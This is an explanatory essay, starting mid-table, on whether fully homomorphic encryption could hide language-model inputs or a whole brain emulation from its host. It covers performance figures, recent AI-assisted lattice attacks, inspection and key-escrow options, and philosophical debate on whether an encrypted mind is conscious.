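| Park and colleagues, March | Llama | 128 tokens | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 s to the first token, then 1 s per token |
| Fan and colleagues, September | Llama-3-8B | All 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s for the prompt |
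| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, October | GPT-2 small | Prompt, choice of token and reply | H100s | 544 s per token |
| You and colleagues, November | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens after a 2-token public prefix | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s for the prompt |

AR-HE is by far the slowest of these systems for its size, but it is the closest to what an encrypted brain emulation would need. An emulation would also have to use its own state as the input to each new step, without anyone decrypting it in between.

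### What the host and an inspector could learn

Fan and colleagues list the information available to their server: the model and its weights, the number of tokens, the encryption settings and the running time. Everything that depends on the prompt stays hidden. The server can't skip a step or stop early based on text it can't read. Its timing and power use should therefore reveal little about the text except its length, whereas similar measurements can leak secrets from some sealed virtual machines.

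In all these systems the host supplies the program, so if the law banned a kind of program, an honest host could enforce the ban without remote attestation by running only software on an approved list. A tenant can hide the program as well as the text, but this takes more computation.

A rule about consent or cruelty would be harder to enforce, because the evidence would be in the data. A host served with a warrant could hand over only ciphertext. If the host had kept the ciphertexts, an innocent tenant could give the inspector the key to decrypt them and see what the server had processed. The tenant should find it difficult to cheat with a false key, since the wrong key produces gibberish. But the right key decrypts everything the tenant encrypted with it, so the tenant would lose all the privacy that the encryption provided.

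Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows its instructions, and FHE on its own doesn't check this. A dishonest host that can't read the encrypted data could still run a different program on it, or run the right program a thousand times, which would be serious if the data were a person.

### Speed and special chips

In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS. They found that encrypted models are roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones, so an answer that normally takes one second would take almost three hours. Only a fifth of the systems ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. They conclude that the method is still impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting for the answer. All four researchers work for Duality Technologies, which sells FHE products, so they have no obvious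 reason to exaggerate the problem.

The newest results don't seem to have reduced the slowdown much. Without encryption, Llama-3-8B needs about two trillion operations to process 128 tokens, which should take an H100 about a hundredth of a second. You et al. needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 with the text encrypted. By this rough estimate, encryption still slows the model by a factor close to 10,000.

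Processing many inputs together makes better use of a chip but doesn't give anyone a quick answer. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-base, a small model that analyses text, on one RTX 5090. That figure is an average over a batch of 256 inputs, which takes about half an hour to process.

Specialized chips may speed up FHE. Intel has demonstrated one called Heracles, which does only FHE arithmetic and can't run an operating system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel found it 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon W7-3455 on seven common FHE operations.

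Subtracting this from the factor of 10,000 would be wrong, because Intel compared Heracles with a Xeon, a general-purpose processor, doing the same encrypted arithmetic. The language-model systems already use GPUs, which are far better at this work than a Xeon. Intel also timed individual operations, while a language model spends time moving data too. Heracles has 48 GB of fast memory, but Fan and colleagues' version of Llama needed almost 59 GiB at its peak, so it would not fit on one card without changes.

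### Learning with errors

The secrecy of CKKS depends on a mathematical problem called learning with errors (LWE), which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Most people learn at school to solve pairs of equations such as 3x + 5y = 31 and 2x + y = 9, where x is 2 and y is 5. LWE has hundreds or thousands of unknowns, uses remainders instead of ordinary numbers, and changes every right-hand side by a small random amount. The school method combines equations to eliminate the unknowns one at a time, but in LWE this also combines the errors, which soon grow large enough to hide the answer.

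A CKKS ciphertext is an equation of this kind with the message added, and the unknowns are the coefficients of the secret key. CKKS uses a variant called Ring-LWE, in which the equations come from polynomials and so have a regular structure. This structure makes CKKS fast enough to use, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

The cryptographer Smart points out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that LWE is the basis of both FHE and most of the new encryption standards that NIST, the American standards institute, chose to withstand quantum computers. Smart was responding to an April 2024 paper in which Yilei Chen proposed a fast quantum algorithm for solving some versions of LWE. Other researchers found a mistake in the algorithm within days. The attacks that AI helped to find in 2026 have held up better.

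### What AI has done to the assumption

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found using AI, on some versions of Ring-LWE. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It does not threaten anyone's data at present. A group of cryptographers who reviewed it estimate in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest of the NIST standards they examined. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run even a small part of such an attack.

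The degree of the ring, which is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, is a large part of what makes Ring-LWE hard. If everything else stays the same, the computation needed for older attacks grows exponentially with the degree. The new attack matters because the computation it needs grows much more slowly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it outperforms older attacks only at extremely large degrees, while the NIST standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

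FHE uses larger rings. Park and colleagues use a degree of 65,536, in the same family of rings that the attack targets. Going from 256 to 65,536 multiplies the degree by 256, but the corresponding part of the exponent in the formula CIRG gives for the new attack only quadruples. FHE also needs a much larger modulus than the NIST standards, which generally makes LWE easier to attack. These comparisons suggest that an improved version of the attack may weaken FHE more than the NIST standards. They don't show how much computation it would take to attack FHE today, and CIRG's estimate covers only the standards.

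CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the attack practical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream scheme in the lattice family, which includes LWE. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice schemes, and some of its results give more reason to trust them. FHE could in principle switch to unstructured LWE, but it would lose much of the efficiency that makes encrypted language models possible.

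A separate AI result has led to attacks that need no quantum computer. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. The next month, in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to turn the refutation into an attack on Ring-LWE with keys made only of 0s and 1s, but found no realistic size at which the attack would beat existing ones. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

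*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives another attack for ordinary computers, on structured LWE with small keys and errors. Its running time is 2 to a power proportional to n/ln ln n, where n is the number of unknowns and ln is the natural logarithm. This grows only slightly more slowly than 2 to a power proportional to n. For n = 65,536, ln ln n is about 2.4, and the unknown constant in the formula could easily cancel out the benefit.

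Other researchers train AI models to recover the keys directly. They train a model on millions of LWE equations to predict the right-hand side from the left (*TAPAS*, 2025). If the model does better than chance, it must have learned something about the key, which the researchers then extract with further queries. In some settings this matches or outperforms conventional attacks, but it has worked mainly on sparse keys, in which most entries are zero. Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) extended it to denser keys by using more training data and repeating examples.

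This research matters for FHE because Park and colleagues also use sparse keys, with every entry equal to −1, 0 or 1. They chose their settings for 128-bit security, so the best known attack should take about 2^128 operations. Better attacks on sparse keys would force them to use denser keys or other settings, which would probably slow the computation.

It-daily's *AI model cracks encryption schemes* reported the year's best-known AI attack on lattice cryptography. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover keys from a small version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. HAWK relies on a different mathematical problem from LWE, so the attack does not carry over to CKKS.

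AI has therefore weakened the theoretical case for Ring-LWE against quantum computers, but nobody has used AI to break FHE at the settings people choose. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing settings with a safety margin now, in case AI improves the attacks. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, but she also co-founded Duality Technologies, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting FHE.

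Stronger settings protect only what people encrypt after adopting them. A host can keep old ciphertexts indefinitely. If someone later finds a practical attack, the host could read them, and so could a thief or an inspector who had obtained a copy.

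## Hiding the program as well, and what an encrypted brain emulation would cost

An FHE server cannot read its tenant's data, but it needs instructions for processing them. In the formal definition in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), the server takes a function and encrypted inputs and computes the encrypted answer. The host therefore has the whole circuit, the fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that its server carries out.

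A host that ran a well-known emulator on an encrypted brain state would know that it was emulating a brain, though not whose. It could probably tell a human brain from a mouse's by the size of the ciphertexts, and it could work out how much time had passed for the emulation by counting the steps. It would not know whether the person was asleep, cheerful or in agony.

An emulator needs a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which, and a strength for each connection. A tenant could save money by leaving these unencrypted, as with the weights of the encrypted language models, but the host might then learn more. No two brains have the same wiring, so anyone with a copy of the person's scan could recognise it. To hide the person's identity, the tenant has to encrypt the wiring as well as the activity.

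What cryptographers call "circuit privacy" stops the tenant from learning about the host's program by studying the encrypted answer. Despite its name, it does not hide the tenant's program from the host.

### Turning the program into data

An ordinary processor is a fixed circuit that can run any program, because it reads the program from memory as data. A tenant can therefore encrypt a program and ask the host to evaluate a processor's circuit on it. The host performs the same operations whether the program adds up invoices or simulates a brain.

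Matsuoka, Banno and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Secure Platform*, built a complete system of this kind. The tenant writes a program in C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a small 16-bit processor that the researchers designed. The tenant encrypts the instructions and the data, sends them to the host and specifies the number of clock cycles to run. In each cycle the host evaluates the processor's circuit, which has about 3,400 logic gates. The system uses TFHE, an FHE scheme that works on single bits and bootstraps at almost every gate.

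A program's memory accesses are harder to hide than its arithmetic. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for RAMs* (2019) describes this as a central difficulty, since the sequence of addresses a program uses can reveal what it is doing. Matsuoka and colleagues' processor hides the addresses by involving every memory cell in each read and write. It reads a value by passing the whole memory through a tree of encrypted switches that lets only the right value out. When it writes a value, it refreshes every cell, so the host can't see which one changed.

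This takes a lot of computation even though the processor has only 512 bytes of memory for the program and 512 for its data. By the researchers' formula, the data memory needs about as much work in each cycle as 4,200 gates, roughly the same as the rest of the processor. Doubling the data memory would nearly double the work it needs.

The host knows the processor's design, the sizes of the two memories, the encryption settings and the number of cycles. It doesn't know the program, the data, the result or whether the program has finished. A finished program sets an encrypted flag and loops endlessly. The host returns the flag with the results, and the tenant decrypts it and says whether to continue. A host running a hidden emulation therefore couldn't tell whether the emulation was still running, had crashed or had ended days ago.

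On a server with eight V100 GPUs, each clock cycle took 0.794 seconds. The main test program, which counts the bits that differ between two numbers, took 966 seconds. An ordinary computer runs it unencrypted in about half a microsecond, so hiding both program and data made it about two billion times slower. This was still a big advance, because the previous best processor of this kind would have needed an estimated 21 minutes per cycle.

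Dumezy, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HEGIDE*, report a 16-bit processor that takes 6.4 milliseconds per cycle, averaged over many program threads. It uses CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted language models, and packs the threads into the same ciphertexts. Its memory moves values along like a conveyor belt, so writing one value doesn't require refreshing all the others. Any one thread waits much longer than 6.4 milliseconds for its next cycle, but an emulation could make use of the parallel threads because it has billions of neurons to update at the same time. Even if HEGIDE reduced the two-billion-fold slowdown by a factor of a hundred, about the gain in throughput reported, a hidden program would still run some 20 million times slower than an ordinary one.

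Killijian hides the program in a different machine, an encrypted Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple device with a tape that mathematicians use as a model of all computers. Killijian notes that most research protects the data but overlooks what the program itself can reveal.

A tenant with an emulation to hide might settle for a disguise that takes less computation. The host could run a general routine for neural networks, with every connection strength encrypted, and would see only that the tenant had a very large network, which might be an emulation or a commercial AI model. The wiring pattern would still have to be hidden, and the most obvious way is to treat every pair of neurons as if they might be connected. With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^22 possible connections, about ten million times as many as the brain has. Cleverer methods of shuffling encrypted signals would take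 far less computation, but nobody has tried them on a network of this size.

### How much computation a brain needs

Sandberg and Bostrom made the best-known estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain in their 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs, so they made estimates for several levels of detail. At each level, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations each part needs per step and by the number of steps per second.

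A spiking model represents each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. For this level they list 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second. These multiply to 10^19 operations per second, but their table gives the total as 10^18, which is the figure usually cited. They describe all the figures as debatable, order-of-magnitude estimates.

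In their table, a model of the electrical activity along each neuron's branches would need 10^22 operations per second, and one that also followed the cell's chemistry would need 10^25. A model that lumps neurons into groups would need only 10^15, though it is hard to see how it could reproduce one person's memories.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the requirements "radically uncertain". They consider two cases, one with simple spiking neurons and the other with neurons divided into five electrical compartments, and conclude that a human brain would need a large GPU cluster, but probably no larger than the biggest that already exist. Other researchers have run a simplified model of about human size on 14,000 GPUs. But neither of the report's cases includes the slow changes in connections that store new memories, so a person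 emulated this way could not form lasting new memories.

Isaak Freeman, a co-author of that report, has given figures of 2 to 3 × 10^15 operations per second for the simple case and 6 × 10^20 for a detailed one, according to BestHub's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds*. Both figures need some caution. At the 4 to 40 operations per millisecond that Zanichelli and colleagues quote for a simple neuron, the neurons alone would use about as much as the low figure, so it may leave out most of the computation at the connections. The high figure is about twelve times what the 50,000 H100s in Freeman's reported plan could supply.

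### The price of encrypting it

Encrypted language models run roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones, according to a survey by Al Badawi and colleagues. If the same slowdown applied to brain emulation, a spiking model that needs 10^18 operations for each second of the emulated person's life would need the equivalent of 10^22.

An H100 can do about 10^15 simple operations per second, so 10,000 of them can do about 10^19. They would take 1,000 seconds to run one second of the encrypted emulation, so one subjective day would take about 2.7 years. Without encryption, the same chips could in theory run the emulation at ten times real time.

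The answer depends almost entirely on the estimate of what a brain needs:

| Model of the brain | Operations per second, unencrypted | Slowdown with FHE on 10,000 chips | One subjective day takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^15 | None | 1 day |
| Simple spiking neurons (Freeman) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 times | 2.5 days |
| Spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
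| The same, with the multiplication corrected | 10^19 | 10,000 times | 27 years |
| Detailed neurons (Freeman) | 6 × 10^20 | 600,000 times | 1,600 years |
| Electrical activity along branches (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | 10 million times | 27,000 years |
| Cell chemistry (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^25 | 10 billion times | 27 million years |

For any given model, these figures are probably too low. The factor of 10,000 comes from systems in which the server could read the model's weights. In an emulation, the connection strengths are much of what makes the person who they are, so the tenant would want to encrypt them. Nearly every multiplication would then be between two encrypted numbers, which is slower.

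Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so an ordinary simulator can skip a connection until a signal arrives. An FHE server can't detect which neurons have fired, so it has to update every connection at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate already assumes this much work, but a well-written unencrypted emulator might need far less, so encryption could multiply the work by well over 10,000.

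The emulation also wouldn't fit in the memory of 10,000 H100s, even unencrypted. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for the spiking model, and the chips have about 800 terabytes in total. Encryption would make the data larger. In Matsuoka and colleagues' system, 512 bytes of data memory grew almost 70,000 times, to over 33 megabytes. CKKS packs numbers much more tightly but still expands them. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips already limit large brain simulations more than processing speed does, and have improved more slowly.

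Renting more chips would not remove all of the delay, because a spiking model advances one millisecond at a time and each step needs the result of the one before. Matsuoka and colleagues report that one TFHE bootstrap takes around 10 milliseconds. If each step needs at least one bootstrap, a subjective second, or 1,000 steps, would take at least about 10 seconds, and even Freeman's simple model could not run at the speed in the table.

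CKKS also adds a small error with each operation, which might matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating deviations smaller than the brain's own random variation, and CKKS's errors could perhaps stay below that level. An out-of-range value would be worse, because it could corrupt the emulated brain without the host noticing.

FHE is still getting faster. According to *FHE Cheddar Tutorial 1* (2026), bootstrapping speed once grew 7.9-fold a year and now grows 1.8-fold a year. At the present rate, a thousandfold speedup would take about twelve years. This speedup would be enough to run the spiking model in the third row at normal speed, if the memory and the delay between steps allowed it.

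Running an encrypted emulation is much closer to feasible for smaller brains. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so a spiking model of its brain would need around 10^15 operations per second. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 chips could run it encrypted in real time, ignoring the delay between steps. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) forecasts that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years, while human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". If anyone hides a suffering emulation behind FHE, the first one may well be of an animal.

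FHE looks like a poor choice for a criminal who wants to hide a human emulation. One subjective day would take 2.7 years and cost about $480 million at a rent of two dollars an hour per chip. A sealed virtual machine also hides the emulation from the host and slows it far less. FHE makes sense only for a very rich and patient tenant who distrusts the chip maker or fears a physical attack on the hardware.

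Hiding the program as well would take more computation than anyone could supply. If the factor of two billion from Matsuoka and colleagues' test applied to the spiking model, one subjective day would take about half a million years to run. So for now, a host running a human emulation under FHE will probably have a good idea of what sort of program it is.

### What an inspector could ask of the key holder

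An inspector who wants to know whose brain is being emulated, or how the tenant is treating it, needs help from whoever holds the secret key. The slow speed gives the inspector more time to get that help before the emulation experiences much. At a thousandth of normal speed, a month spent obtaining a court order is about 43 minutes for the emulation, though that is still a long time if it is being tortured.

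The simplest demand is for the key itself. Some countries already have laws for this, such as Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which lets the authorities order people to hand over encryption keys. Refusing can mean up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A tenant who faced a much longer sentence for torture might prefer to refuse, or might claim to have lost the key, which is hard to disprove. The key in Matsuoka and colleagues' system is only about 24 kilobytes, so it is easy to hide or delete.

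Disclosing the key would also let an inspector read all of the emulated person's memories and make a working copy of that person. A kidnapping victim might accept this in exchange for rescue, but someone living contentedly on a server rented by a tenant who had done nothing wrong would have good reason to object.

The inspector could instead ask for the answer to one question. FHE lets anyone with the ciphertexts and the tenant's public keys compute on the encrypted data, so the host could run the inspector's test on the encrypted brain and the tenant could decrypt only the result. The test might compare the encrypted scan with a register of stolen scans and return yes or no. This would work much better for detecting kidnapping than cruelty, because no one knows how to write a reliable test for suffering.

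The tenant and the inspector would each need protection against cheating. Matsuoka and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could send the tenant the encrypted secret key in place of the flag that shows whether the program has finished. If the tenant decrypted it, the host would learn the key. An inspector's test creates the same danger, so the tenant would need to check what the ciphertext contained before decrypting it. The inspector would need a proof that the tenant had decrypted it correctly and had not simply answered "no".

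A law could avoid depending on the tenant's cooperation by requiring the key to be split in advance. Cryptographers can split a key among three parties so that any two can decrypt the data together, while one alone learns nothing. The tenant, a court and an independent guardian for emulated people might each hold a share. The court and the guardian could then decrypt the data if the tenant refused, but a single corrupt official could not.

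This has the usual drawbacks of giving governments access to encrypted data, but the stakes are higher because anybody who stole two shares could steal a person. A tenant could also get around it by encrypting the emulation twice and sharing only the outer key, so that inspectors who decrypted the first layer would find more ciphertext. Each layer might multiply the computation needed by 10,000, or 100 million for both, so this isn't practical for a human brain today. A host could also prevent it by refusing to run FHE software as the tenant's program.

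Inspectors would best protect privacy by demanding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Before the run begins, the tenant could prove that the encrypted brain state matches a scan whose owner had signed a consent form, without revealing which scan it was. The tenant would have to do this only once, so it might be practical. To cover unauthorised copies, the proof would also have to show that nobody had already used the same consent for another run.

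Proving something about the run itself is much harder. The statement has to cover every input the tenant supplies, and the proof has to show that the host carried out each step correctly. With current methods, this can multiply the running time under FHE by another 10,000 to a million. A subjective day that took 2.7 years would then take at least 27,000 years. Lawmakers would also have to express "this person was not tortured" as a mathematical condition on the brain's states, and no one knows how to do that.

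If the tenant and the key are in another country, the inspector may have only the host to question. The host can't disclose a key it never received, and it holds a share of the key only if the tenant agreed to provide one at the start. It also can't prove anything about the encrypted brain, because a zero-knowledge proof requires the secret facts, which the host doesn't know. If the server is abroad and the tenant is at home, the inspector can demand the key or a proof from the tenant directly. A foreign host that wanted to help could supply only the ciphertexts, the circuit and its customer records.

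A cooperative host can still stop the run, and more safely than with a sealed virtual machine, which loses everything in memory when it shuts down. Under FHE the host can save the encrypted state to disk and keep it for as long as necessary. If the tenant is arrested years later and gives up the key, the police could decrypt the emulation as it was when the host stopped it. If the tenant has destroyed the key, the host could restart the emulation, but nobody could ever find out who it was or get it out.

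## Whether an encrypted computation could contain a mind

A law against torturing emulations protects someone only if emulations can suffer. Even if unencrypted emulations can, it is unclear whether one run under FHE would be a person in pain whom nobody can observe or just arithmetic that nobody experiences. Only a few writers have discussed this, mostly in talks, blog posts and online comments.

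### The key in another galaxy

The best-known version of the puzzle comes from *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who credits it to a former student, Andy Drucker. Suppose someone simulates a person's brain under FHE and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. Everyone in our galaxy would see a computer turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. Would the computer still be producing the person's consciousness?

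The question is awkward for anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation, because they have to decide which computations count. Aaronson mentions other cases that test this view. In one, each person on Earth simulates one neuron by passing pieces of paper around, and a second of thought takes years. In another, a lookup table larger than the observable universe stores a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli.

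Aaronson tentatively suggests that a conscious system must do more than compute. It must also take part in the "arrow of time", by constantly picking up microscopic fluctuations and irreversibly amplifying them into stable large-scale records. A brain may well do this, since the state of a few ion channels might decide whether a neuron fires. A digital computer is different, because someone can copy its 0s and 1s and predict its behaviour from them without knowing what its atoms are doing. Aaronson calls this a "clean digital abstraction layer" and considers it an open question whether an animal brain has one.

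If consciousness requires certain physical fluctuations in the hardware, FHE might not be able to hide a conscious mind. FHE encrypts numbers, but it would not conceal the fluctuations, and an encrypted emulation that left them out would not be conscious.

Aaronson doesn't claim to know that this view is true, and recommends it mainly because it would settle so many puzzles at once. The view also gives no reason to single out encryption, since an ordinary emulation on a digital computer has a clean abstraction layer too and would be just as unconscious.

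In a LessWrong discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a commenter pointed out an odd consequence of Aaronson's rule. In the commenter's example, a simulated person runs on a quantum computer that is sealed off from its surroundings. Later, a random event decides whether the computer releases its waste heat into space or runs the whole simulation backwards to its starting point. The person's life up to then was the same in both cases, but by Aaronson's rule they were conscious only in the first. Aaronson accepts that one might in principle have to look billions of years ahead to find out whether something is conscious, which a criminal court couldn't do.

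Aaronson also suggests that nobody can do irreversible harm to a digital mind, because its owner could restore it from a backup, or even run the computation backwards to "untorture" it. Restoring a backup would remove the memory of the torture, but if the emulation was conscious at the time, it still suffered.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion distinguishes between being conscious and being able to prove it. In the commenter's story, two encrypted emulations of the same design are both working out whether they are conscious. An employee accidentally ruins the key to one of them by getting water on it. The other emulation, whose key still works, gives a convincing proof that it is conscious. The first emulation has lost its means of showing that it is conscious, but it would be strange if the accident had also made it unconscious.

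### A year on a stranger's computer

In January 2017 Jason Resch proposed a version closer to a commercial service. Someone encrypts a complete snapshot of their own brain and sends it to a stranger. The stranger's computer advances the encrypted brain through a year of simulated time and returns the result. The owner decrypts it and gets a snapshot of the brain as it would be a year later.

Resch asks whether anyone lived through that year. If so, a mind had access to its own thoughts without the key to them. If not, the emulation was, at least until the owner decrypted it, a philosophical zombie, something that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Resch also asks whether it would matter if the owner decrypted every step along the way, or if somebody deleted the key before the computation began.

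Stathis Papaioannou replied that encryption should make no difference, because people can't decrypt their own brains either. We aren't aware of our neural processes and couldn't match them to our thoughts if we were. Bruno Marchal agreed that nothing would change from the emulated person's point of view, but would still refuse the procedure for fear of not arriving at the intended destination. Marchal would also refuse ordinary teleportation if told that the operators had lost the key to the box at the other end.

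The simulated person's memories make it hard to believe that the experience comes from decryption. If the simulation included a body and surroundings, the decrypted person would remember a year of conversations, meals and bad nights, but the owner decrypts only the final state. If decryption produced the experience, then either a year of experience would happen during the decryption, or the person would have detailed memories of experiences that no one had.

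Commenters on *celene's thoughts on consciousness* disagree about this. One argues that people can always invent a "decryption" that does part of the emulation. For instance, the server might compute a rough version and leave the decryption to fill in the detail. This is true, but it moves part of the emulator to the tenant's computer, whereas decryption in CKKS is the same short calculation whatever the message is. Another replies that with a suitable scheme, people could find the key by guessing and checking on many machines that each need very little memory, and that process doesn't look like it could produce a mind.

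### Taylor's argument

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), gives the most detailed argument that an encrypted emulation could be conscious. Taylor also thinks such a mind would be a problem for physicalism, the view that everything real is physical. The argument is mainly about beliefs, such as a person's belief that there is a wall behind them, which avoids some of the disputes about feelings.

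| Taylor's claim | How someone could reject it |
|---|---|
| Minds and their beliefs are real | Deny that mental states exist |
| The physical state of the universe fixes every mental state | Believe in souls, or in zombies that are physically identical to us |
| A digital computer could be conscious | Hold that only living tissue can be conscious |
| FHE can resist any computer that physics allows | Expect someone to find a fast way of breaking it |
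| Encrypting a conscious computation leaves it conscious if the key is nearby | Accept conscious computers but not encrypted ones |
| Moving the key away makes no difference | Believe that consciousness stops or fades at some distance from the key |
| Destroying the distant key makes no difference | Believe that consciousness can depend on remote events that don't affect the computer |

Taylor regards encryption as just another layer of software, like a virtual machine, when the key is nearby. A company might encrypt the emulations it employs while they work, hoping to get the work done without anyone having to experience it. The decrypted results might include papers about consciousness, and Taylor finds it dubious that nobody was conscious while writing them.

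Now somebody moves the key away, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. If consciousness stopped at some distance, moving the key back a centimetre would presumably restore it. Then they destroy the key. No signal of this could reach the computer for a year, and even then the computation would continue unchanged. If destroying the key had ended consciousness, guessing the key later would have to bring it back, again without changing the computation.

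Nobody has proved that FHE is secure. If someone broke it, the encrypted mind would no longer be a special problem for physicalism, though it would still be a mind if Taylor's other claims are right.

### From plain to encrypted

Most of the dispute about encryption concerns the step from a plain computation to an encrypted one with the key nearby. Taylor accepts this step mainly because the decrypted results are the same. But a giant lookup table would also give the same results, and many people who believe computers can be conscious would deny that looking up an answer involves any thought.

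Unlike a lookup table, which skips the computation, FHE carries out the original program. Every operation in the emulator has a counterpart on the ciphertexts, and anyone with the key could decrypt the state of any neuron at any step. If a mind consists in how its states lead to later ones, that pattern is still present. The server also does far more work than it would for a plain emulation.

Taylor defends the idea that computers could be conscious partly with an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, engineers gradually turn a person's brain into a simulation that behaves the same way. If the simulation has no experiences, the person's experiences must have faded or suddenly vanished while the person went on talking normally, and both seem implausible.

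The same test applies to encryption. A computer running a conscious emulation could encrypt a single neuron, so that it encrypts the signals going in and decrypts the signal coming out. It could then do the same to the neighbouring neurons and stop decrypting the signals that pass between them. Eventually it would decrypt only the signals to the muscles. The emulated person's behaviour would never change, so anybody who thinks that encryption removes experience has to explain when the experience disappeared.

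A critic could answer that encryption changes what happens in the hardware in a way that matters. In an ordinary emulator, a particular pattern of voltages represents a neuron firing. Under FHE, the number for "fired" is different every time, and nobody without the key can tell it from the number for "silent".

Shiller's *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* proposes a measure that might support this critic. The measure, enbrainment, is the degree to which dedicated parts of the hardware carry out the main parts of an algorithm. CKKS spreads each encrypted number across all the coefficients of its ciphertext, so an encrypted emulation would have very little enbrainment. But an unencrypted emulation on a rack of GPUs wouldn't have much either, since any chip can process any neuron. Low enbrainment might be a reason to doubt that either emulation is conscious, but it doesn't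 clearly distinguish the two.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepts that an encrypted mind is conscious but gives it a weight that falls exponentially with the length of the key. With a 128-bit key, the mind would count for about 3 × 10^-39 as much as an unencrypted one. This implies that a torturer could make the torture almost harmless by choosing a longer key, which is hard to believe.

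If computers can be conscious at all, then, encrypted ones probably can be too.

### Whether such a mind exceeds physics

Suppose that an encrypted emulation is conscious and that nobody has the key. The computer's physical state still fixes what the emulated person believes. But to work out those beliefs from the physical state, an observer would have to break the encryption, and no computer that physics allows could do this in a reasonable time. The emulated person, meanwhile, knows their own beliefs without any effort. Taylor describes this as mind exceeding physics and sees three ways to make sense of it:

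- Mind exceeds reality. Even an observer who knew everything real could not efficiently work out what the person believes. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory, because producing the experience seems to need an enormous extra computation that doesn't happen anywhere.
- Reality has more computing power than physics. Our universe might depend on something deeper, much as a simulated world depends on the computer running it, and this deeper level could break encryption that nobody inside the universe can.
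- Reality contains more information than physics. Facts about minds exist in addition to the microscopic physical facts, so there is no need to compute them.

Taylor favours the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

In the comments, J Bostock finds the first option the most intuitive. Bostock sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Bostock also suggests that an observer might make a causal model of an encrypted brain in the same way as of an unencrypted one, but Taylor replies that the search for the right model would probably be intractable.

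Adele Lopez thinks the argument doesn't depend on consciousness, because a simulated robot with sensors and basic logic would also "know" things about its surroundings, and encrypting it would raise the same problem. Lopez adds that there are many ways to match physical states to knowledge, and that preferring the simpler ones avoids the paradox in practice. Another commenter points out that the physical state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, even if nobody could efficiently calculate it.

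Bostock seems to be right that there is nothing surprising here. A list of the distances between a million cities determines the shortest route through all of them, although finding it might take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody concludes from this that the route is more than geography. The server also clearly did the computation that produced the encrypted person's thoughts. Translating those thoughts is difficult, but only outsiders need the translation.

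Taylor now seems less troubled too. In a comment on *celene's thoughts on consciousness*, Taylor writes that encrypted consciousness is not paradoxical, and that a mind doesn't need to feel its inputs in the form the hardware receives them.

### If computation is not enough

Many people reject the idea of conscious computers. The philosopher John Searle held that brains have biological causal powers that programs lack. Aaronson complains that this view leaves those powers unexplained, but nobody has explained why computation should produce experience either.

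Taylor's other arguments for conscious computers would not have persuaded Searle. One is that if no computer could imitate a brain's behaviour, some physical processes would have to be impossible to compute, which is doubtful. But Searle could accept a perfect imitation and still deny that it felt anything. Taylor also argues that if computers could never be conscious, we would know that we don't live in a computer simulation, which he considers a presumptuous claim. But any theory that limits what can be conscious similarly implies that we are not among the things it excludes.

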